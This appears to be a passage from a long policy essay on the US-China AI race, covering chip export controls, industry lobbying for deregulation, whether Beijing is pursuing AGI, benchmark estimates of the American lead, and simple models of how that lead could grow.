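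A shortage of licences doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures showing that between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had asked to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. Those included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The figures show how many chips the government was willing to let companies sell, but they are a weaker guide to how much computing power China gained, because they count approvals rather than deliveries.

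The same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries, a gap that Anthropic had complained about. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The department issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal. The scandal increased concern about this kind of rental, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", although the administration's advisers had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

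Congress has been moving back towards denying China advanced chips since the H200 decision. Within two weeks, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). His committee approved a version in January 2026 that would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

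In early December the bill gained the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he had backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months. The administration already keeps Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would mostly stop Trump from changing his mind. For now, America sells China its older chips case by case, withholds the newer ones, and tries to stop Chinese companies from renting either abroad.

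### Who gains

Companies profit from each of these policies. Nvidia gains from exports, and its shares rose on the H200 announcement. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing Situational Awareness. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

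Other companies have used the race to win government money. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and one of its former managing directors, Michael Kratsios, became one of Trump's senior technology officials.

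Sam Altman had made a similar argument in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for more kinds of help. Its submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. According to Abiri, OpenAI also wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned that differing state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

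Some of these requests have much more to do with China than others. More data centres give American labs more compute, which matters on almost any view of the race. Looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money, but they would help America against China only if paying for training data would slow American labs down, or if Chinese labs gained much from using the same data for free.

Companies have made the same argument directly to voters. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the China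 argument may not have decided the outcome.

The sums have since grown. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. That August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally.

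This evidence shows what companies wanted and spent, but not how much they changed policy. Trump's advisers came from the same circle of investors and may have held these views anyway. The industry has also lost some fights. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing to China, but it didn't become law. Despite Nvidia's donation, both parties are working on a ban on its best chips.

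### The race as a reason not to regulate

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, because each month gained does more for its security than oversight could. Senator Ted Cruz came close to stating this belief in 2025, when he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

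Abiri accepts that AI matters to national security but doesn't think deregulation makes a country safer, partly because moving faster doesn't create a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly.

A small gap can also support the opposite conclusion. If China is that close, America could lose its lead after even a short delay. Abiri's argument therefore holds only if a lead of a few months matters little. That is plausible for most products, but not for AI that improves itself, if Aschenbrenner is right.

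Abiri also doubts that rules slow innovation much. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and he cites a review of research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That research may be a fair guide to AI rules that only add a cost, such as a requirement to disclose test results, but it is little help in predicting what a limit on model size would do.

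Abiri's strongest argument is that deregulation creates dangers at home, whether or not the US keeps its lead. In the near term, he expects it to remove liability for harm and checks on where online content comes from, which would help foreign governments spread disinformation. Within a few years, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and deregulation would remove the tests and screening that might stop them. In the longer term, companies racing to build AGI would have strong reasons to neglect keeping it under control. Each country's deregulation also puts pressure on the others to follow, and Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. He sees a similar pressure in Beijing, where officials softened the 2023 rules to support the industry.

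American rules don't bind Chinese developers, so testing American models offers only limited protection if a terrorist can download a capable Chinese open-weight model. But some of the safeguards Abiri wants don't depend on who built the model. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences. This would hinder a terrorist whichever country's AI had designed them, so the race with China is no reason to drop a rule requiring such checks.

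Abiri is less fair when he treats almost every appeal to American leadership as part of the same retreat from oversight. He cites Anthropic's submission to the Action Plan as an example. In it, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but also asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system. Wanting power stations to be easier to build is compatible with wanting tighter limits on the release of dangerous models.

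### Does it matter who profits?

Abiri concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests. Even if he is right, China could still be racing, and a Chinese lead could still be dangerous.

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners can't check a claim for themselves. Altman's 2017 claim was about a foreign project that outsiders couldn't inspect, and he used it to ask for billions of dollars, so officials had good reason to be suspicious. Chhabra also speaks for a company with money at stake, but anyone who doubts his figures on chip production can look for better ones. He took them from public testimony by Kessler and the commerce secretary, whose department later approved the sales Chhabra opposed.

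Some people who profit from the race framing also ask for rules that would cost them money. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wants the government to test AI systems, including his own company's. He told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would only hand power to adversaries, but in 2026 he called for slower development. In September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue by ending service to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China.

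These choices are some evidence of sincerity, but they also have commercial explanations. Refusing Chinese-owned customers may make distillation harder, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small competitor. That was Andreessen's complaint about big AI companies that ask for regulation.

The lobbying weakens one common reason for believing in the race, that nearly everyone in Washington seems to believe in it. Officials hear the claim from advertisers, donors, and former colleagues now in industry, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. Its supporters need other evidence that China is racing and that losing would be as bad as they think.

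The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, where the foundation's founder and former chief executive has worked since 2025. It also funded two research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip strategy. Transformer discloses all this, and its article criticises the thinking behind that strategy, which suggests the funding didn't dictate its conclusions.

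The article draws on a paper that its author was writing with three others, including Transformer's editor and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Abiri cites earlier work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two critiques aren't fully independent. Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state institution, and holds research posts at Yale and in Singapore. Anyone who rejects OpenAI's case for racing because of who pays its staff would have to reject Abiri's case against deregulation for the same reason, but who pays them doesn't show whether either case is correct.

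## Is China racing for the same goal?

China competes hard with America for AI customers, chips and military strength. The evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first is much weaker, although some Chinese companies say they want to. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, Graylin also accepts that the competition is real, but thinks the belief in a decisive race to AGI needs closer examination.

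### What Beijing's plans aim for

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry. That is about $190 billion in today's money, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely. He compares the target with a forecast that the 2030 market will be worth $155 billion in China, $224 billion in the United States and $827 billion worldwide. Even if China met its target, it would have less than a quarter of that world market. Lovely sees this as a normal ambition for a growing industry rather than a bid for AGI, which some forecasters think could more than double output per person every year.

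In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries as the plan, China met the plan's target four years early and without AGI.

The plan also aimed for world leadership. An early South China Morning Post column, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, described it as a national programme to overtake America by 2030. That aim is compatible with Lovely's reading, because a country can want to lead an industry without expecting to dominate the world through it.

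China's most comprehensive AI strategy today is the AI+ Initiative, which according to Transformer makes no reference to AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into traditional industries. Officials hope AI will boost the economy and help with China's demographic problems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that the armed forces wanted it for attack and defence (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

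The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than human-level ability. Chinese planners evidently use urgent language when they want urgent action, and they didn't use it for AGI as they did for American export controls, which the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome, especially in semiconductors.

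Xi's speech that July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), didn't mention AGI or superintelligence either. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

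These offers were part of a contest for influence. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described Xi's programme as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy.

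Beijing's priorities seemed much the same in September. VandeHei wrote in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) that Chinese officials were "laser-focused" on spreading AI through the economy in ways they could monitor and steer. After a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

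In November, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal didn't call for slowing down, and it may have been expressing only its own view. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump, so it may have been partly a diplomatic signal.

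If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that governments that fear superintelligence will also want it, the article could be an early sign that China will join the race. But it could equally be a sign that Beijing has found a reason to hold back.

### What Chinese companies want and can afford

Several Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so, and Alibaba's has called AGI the company's main objective. Alibaba also has a roadmap to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established technology companies that explicitly want to build superintelligence.

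Some Chinese developers also want AI to do the research that improves it. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". According to the LessWrong post, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba seems to be an exception.

These companies have far less money and compute than their American rivals. The table combines figures from Chan and Transformer with estimates the writer Dan Wang published in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

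| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by large technology companies | Alibaba: over $53 billion in three years | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: $650 billion in 2026 |
| Money raised by an AI developer | Zhipu: about $2 billion in total | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| Compute | One-seventh of the American total | About seven times the Chinese total |
| Electricity capacity added since 2020 | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts | About 200 gigawatts |

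Alibaba's plan works out to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each. The comparison leaves out other big Chinese companies, such as Tencent and Huawei, but they would have to spend enormous sums to close the gap.

Government money doesn't close the spending gap either. Amadori and colleagues report that China has announced a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture capital fund with "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) as a key target. Even if China spent both sums on AI in a single year, the total would be less than half of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

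China's spending on robots might still bring it closer to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, some of China's robotics research is also AGI research, so America can't treat every investment in robots as proof that China has a different goal.

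China may also be focusing on adoption partly because its resources are limited. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Chan attributes China's approach to both limited resources and government priorities. To the extent that a lack of chips explains the approach, China might change course once it had more of them. That possibility is a better argument for export controls than the claim that China is already racing.

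### China's crash programme is for chips

Beijing does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors. He argues that American policy greatly accelerated it, first when the Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and then when the Biden administration imposed export controls. Chinese officials responded by trying to build nearly the whole supply chain at home.

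Chinese chipmakers have made substantial progress. They supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

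The programme reflects a real fear of dependence. ChinaTechNews' *China's Concerns over AI Development and Tech Race with US* (2026), a short trade-press report, says Beijing is worried about falling behind America and the restrictions on Nvidia's chips exposed China's vulnerability. But a government could have that worry whether it wanted the chips for superintelligence or for car factories.

Beijing's treatment of its own labs suggests that it isn't in a hurry to reach superintelligence. It limits their purchases of Nvidia chips so that they will buy Chinese ones, even though Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If Beijing expected superintelligence within a few years and wanted it first, it would have good reason to let its labs buy every Nvidia chip they could get. The policy makes more sense if Beijing expects the competition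 to last for decades. It could also be preparing for Washington to cut off the supply completely, which would matter in a race to superintelligence too.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a leading critic of the belief that China is racing for AI dominance. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he argues that the race began as fiction and largely remains so. He says that a race needs more than one country, and that in important respects the Chinese don't describe AI as a contest for dominance. He sees the real race to AGI as one between companies, most of them American.

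Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. This is partly why he considers it dangerous to claim that China is racing. If Americans race because they wrongly believe that claim, China may start racing too, and both countries may then neglect safety.

His argument combines a claim about the past, a claim about the present and a prediction, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

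**China was not racing to build superintelligence when the idea of a US-China AI race took hold.** The evidence for this is good. China's 2017 AI plan set ordinary commercial targets, and even Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to race, thought in 2024 that China had not yet started. But the idea was partly true, because China openly wanted to lead the world in AI.

There is reasonable evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence now, including Beijing's plans and its limits on Nvidia chips. Transformer argues that a serious state-led AGI project would need centralised compute, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise it. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese labs publish their models' parameters and detailed technical reports.

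On the other hand, Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China has told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might give away secrets or be detained. Inconsistent behaviour is also little proof that a country isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues note that America's decision to sell H200 chips to China doesn't look like racing either, yet few people would conclude from it that American labs aren't trying to build AGI.

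China may be racing in secret. A government that wanted superintelligence first would have little reason to announce it, and a plan from 2017 is almost no guide to what officials privately think now. Physical evidence is more reliable than official documents here, because frontier models need huge numbers of chips. China has a seventh of America's compute, so Beijing could hardly supply a large secret project without taking chips from Chinese companies, whose engineers and customers would probably notice.

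A sudden stop in publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and so suspected that America was working on an atomic bomb. Chinese AI labs are still publishing, although a smaller government project could exist alongside them.

The objection that China could start late is harder to answer. China already has capable labs, many researchers and plenty of electricity, so it could begin by pooling the chips its companies own. Evidence about its plans in 2026 can't rule out a start in 2028. Some signs would probably be visible early, such as labs no longer publishing their best models or Beijing suddenly letting them buy as many Nvidia chips as they can.

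**American rhetoric could make China race.** This prediction has the least evidence. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. For that to happen, Chinese leaders would have to take American talk of a race seriously, conclude that superintelligence is both achievable and decisive, and move money and chips towards building it. They have heard such talk for years, and so far have put their main effort into AI adoption and chips.

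The best precedent is China's semiconductor programme, which shows that Beijing can respond to American pressure with a huge national effort. But China was responding to the loss of supplies, which is a much stronger reason to act than a slogan. The precedent is more useful for predicting how China might respond if America set up the government AGI project that a congressional commission proposed in 2024.

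China might also start racing if American models began to improve themselves rapidly, even if nobody in Washington had ever talked about a race. Less talk of a race would therefore remove only one of the possible causes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about a danger that exists even if nobody starts racing. If some decision-makers think AI could bring permanent dominance and others see it as an ordinary technology, they may struggle to make stable agreements or deter each other. He asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. Similarly, an American official might defend chip controls as a way to prevent a catastrophe, while a Chinese official who thinks AI is like electricity sees them as an attempt to keep China poor.

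### How Chinese scholars describe the race

Some Chinese commentators already interpret American policy this way. In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who said that both sides of the American dispute over slowing AI down wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). State media are a poor guide to the range of Chinese opinion, but the report suggests that people in China may see even a sincere American call for restraint as a tactic.

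In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the race framing hides how much the United States and China depend on each other for supply chains, researchers and open-source software. She also thinks it rewards speed over safety and makes each country see the other's precautions as hostile. Her most original point is that a country expecting hostility may mistake an AI malfunction for an attack, because the two can be hard to tell apart and there may be little time to check.

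Her point about interdependence is weakening, since Washington restricts chip sales and Beijing is trying to replace American suppliers. Her other objections are about the harm the race framing does, so they could be correct even if China were racing.

Xiao doesn't deny that China competes. In *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, August 2026), she wrote that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had strengthened the perception that China was a leading AI power and no longer just catching up. She contrasted two visions of AI, as a strategic asset and as a global public good, and associated China with the second.

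This contrast is too flattering to China, which also treats chips as a strategic asset. Giving models away can be a competitive strategy as well as a public service. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, and that developers from Japan to Africa are building on them. A company benefits from building its product on a free Chinese model, but an American AI developer may lose a customer as a result.

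## How large is the US lead, and would the leader stay ahead?

The best American AI models are roughly three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on who measures and how. America is much further ahead in compute, while China is ahead in electricity and manufacturing. But a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently only if rivals can't copy the leader, or if AI improves itself so fast that their copies come too late.

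### Three months or nine?

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's test scores and finding the first American model that did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index of test results. On December 3, Kimi led all open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, but the result also serves as a rough comparison of the two countries because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones aren't. America's best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

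Most other estimates are larger. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and UK AISI, its British counterpart, ran their own tests on Chinese models. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's results over time, including a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Epoch's cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, and Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, gave overall judgements.

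| When (2026) | Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| July | UK AISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Council on Foreign Relations | China overall | 6 to 8 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
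| October | Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Freedom Frequency | Chinese labs overall | 6 to 9 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 months |

The eight-month estimate from May and the three-month estimate from December measure different things, so the difference between them does not mean that China narrowed the gap over that period.

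The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both results can be accurate. In one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 100, which left almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so companies can't easily train their models for it.

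CAISI also chose its tests before seeing any results, which is a good reason to trust its figure more than DeepSeek's. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a similar pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. CAISI's scale implies that if V4 Pro had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

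The gap also varies by skill. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a four-month-old American model on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Based on that test, McGuire estimated that K3 was about six months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka estimated that it was 95 days behind in general ability at its release.

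The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, since a model falls further behind every day until its successor comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. The gap was only 52 days if counted from October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. That day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another widely used index, where three leading American models scored 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, did better. So on some tests China had the second-best model on the market, even though it was weeks or months behind in time.

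Unreleased models make all these figures less certain. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for instance, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count five months from that announcement to their report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. The count would have started later if based on public releases, or earlier if based on when Anthropic first had the model.

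If American companies hold models back longer, the public gap will shrink even if their private lead stays the same. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well, so the private gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. The private gap matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use a model for research long before it sells it.

The US lead seems to be about three months on widely used public tests and six to nine months on unfamiliar or difficult work. The larger figure is probably more relevant to the contest for military power or superintelligence, because countries would need AI to do tasks that no test covers.

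### Compute, electricity and factories

Wang says America's roughly sevenfold lead in compute is growing because only American labs can freely buy the newest chips. He used to think China was better placed to win in the long run, since it has more electricity, more researchers and a better-coordinated effort to use AI throughout its economy. He changed his mind over the past year, citing China's shortage of compute, its weak economy and its entrepreneurs' fear of the government.

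China's lead in electricity is likely to last. It has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, whereas America has none. But a data centre needs both chips and electricity, so spare power won't help China much until it has more chips. America's chips need power too, and Wang says America hasn't matched China at supplying data centres with electricity.

Adoption is harder to compare. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese people said they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Optimism should make it easier to bring AI into offices and hospitals, but it doesn't measure actual use. Wang also sees "tremendous energy" among American businesses looking for new uses.

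As with export controls, timing affects how much each advantage matters. Compute probably matters most if superintelligence is only a few years away, while power stations and factories matter more if the contest lasts for decades.

China has a seventh of America's compute but is only a few months behind. This is partly because no company uses all of its country's compute to train a single model, and American companies also need chips to serve their customers. Another reason is that Chinese companies use American technology. According to McGuire, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took from American labs. K3 is also too large for an ordinary laptop, and almost all the chips that can run it come from American companies. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology just to keep its position.

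### How rivals catch up

A follower can copy the leader's products, read its research, steal its models or hire its people.

In AI, copying a product usually means distilling it. As evidence that Moonshot did this, McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often gives its name as Claude when asked, and that its writing resembles Claude Fable's. The name proves little by itself, because the internet now contains a lot of text from Claude, which any company might collect. But all three leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a huge scale.

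Distillation can't reproduce the whole training process, so the follower still needs compute for the rest. The follower also needs access to the leader's model. A lab can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

A company can help its rivals just by showing that an idea works, as OpenAI did with o1. Published research helps them more. Many Chinese labs publish detailed reports, so Americans can benefit too.

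Theft could close a gap much faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can stop the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that quick fixes could get them to level four or five within months. They therefore think a rival state may always be able to catch up by stealing the leader's model.

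A stolen model would save China the cost of training one, but China would still need chips to run it and experts to improve it. With a seventh of the compute, it could run far fewer copies than America. That would be a serious handicap if the copies were doing AI research.

Hiring currently favours America. Wang says Chinese researchers go there for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. But researchers can also return home or move to a competitor, and they can then tell their new employer which experiments failed. This knowledge is useful, and companies rarely publish it.

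### How a lead could grow

The leader also has advantages that compound. It earns more from its models and can spend the money on chips for the next ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies with closed models may also pull ahead by training them directly on user feedback. A company with more users would then have better models, which would attract more users.

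Recursive self-improvement could make a much bigger difference. Rivals can't distil a model that a lab keeps for its own research. They might still steal it or hire people who worked on it, but a six-week-old model may not help them much if the leader has replaced it twice since.

Whether the leader would stay ahead depends a lot on how AI ability grows, as three simplified illustrations show. They are not forecasts, and each treats AI ability as a single number, which it isn't.

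METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of its tasks involve software. Suppose that both countries' models improve at this rate and that China is six months behind. American models can then always complete tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). When Chinese models can do 10-hour tasks, American models can do 32-hour ones, and 3.6 months later the figures are 20 and 64 hours. The difference in hours has doubled, but the ratio is the same and China is still six months behind. These figures compare only task length, and a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make a country twice as powerful.

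The ratio would be 1.8 with Raschka's three-month gap and 5.7 with a nine-month gap. America stays ahead in all these cases, but its lead doesn't grow.

In Illustration 2, growth runs away because better AI speeds up research so much that ability grows at a rate proportional to its square. This means dA/dt = kA², where A is ability, t is time and k is a constant. A country that starts at A₀ has ability A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kA₀). The leader starts at 2, the follower starts at 1, and k is 1/12 per month.

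| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 times |
| 5 | 12 | 1.7 | 7 times |
| 6 | Infinite | 2 | Infinite |

The leader's ability becomes infinite after six months because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes three months, the second six weeks, the third about three weeks, and so on. By the end of the six months, the follower has only reached 2, the level where the leader began.

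No real AI could become infinitely capable. A shortage of chips or electricity, or the time it takes to run experiments, would eventually slow the leader down. But if each doubling in capability took less time than the last, even for a while, that would support Chris Brose's claim that the leader's models would improve faster than its rival's. Steady doubling would not support it, because both countries would then improve at the same rate.

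The follower in this illustration is never more than six months behind. If nothing interfered, its ability would also become infinite, in month 12. The leader therefore has about six months to use its great advantage.

**Illustration 3: the follower copies.** Suppose that the leader doubles every 3.6 months, as in Illustration 1, and that the follower improves only by copying, which gains it 20 percent of the gap each month. Copying gains the follower more when the gap is larger, so a small gap widens and a large one narrows until the follower is growing at the same rate as the leader.

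That rate is ln 2/3.6, or about 0.193 a month. If r is the follower's ability as a share of the leader's, then 0.193r = 0.2(1 − r), so r is about 0.51. The leader's ability was 51 percent of its present level about 3.5 months ago, so the follower ends up about 3.5 months behind, whatever the initial gap.

Better security would lengthen this lead, but not by much. If the follower could copy only 10 percent of the gap a month, it would settle 5.6 months behind. If it copied 20 percent a month but also did research as productive as the leader's, it would end up almost level.

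The gap so far looks most like the first or the third illustration. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. With runaway growth, even a constant gap in time would mean a fast-growing gap in test scores, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the American models on both indexes above.

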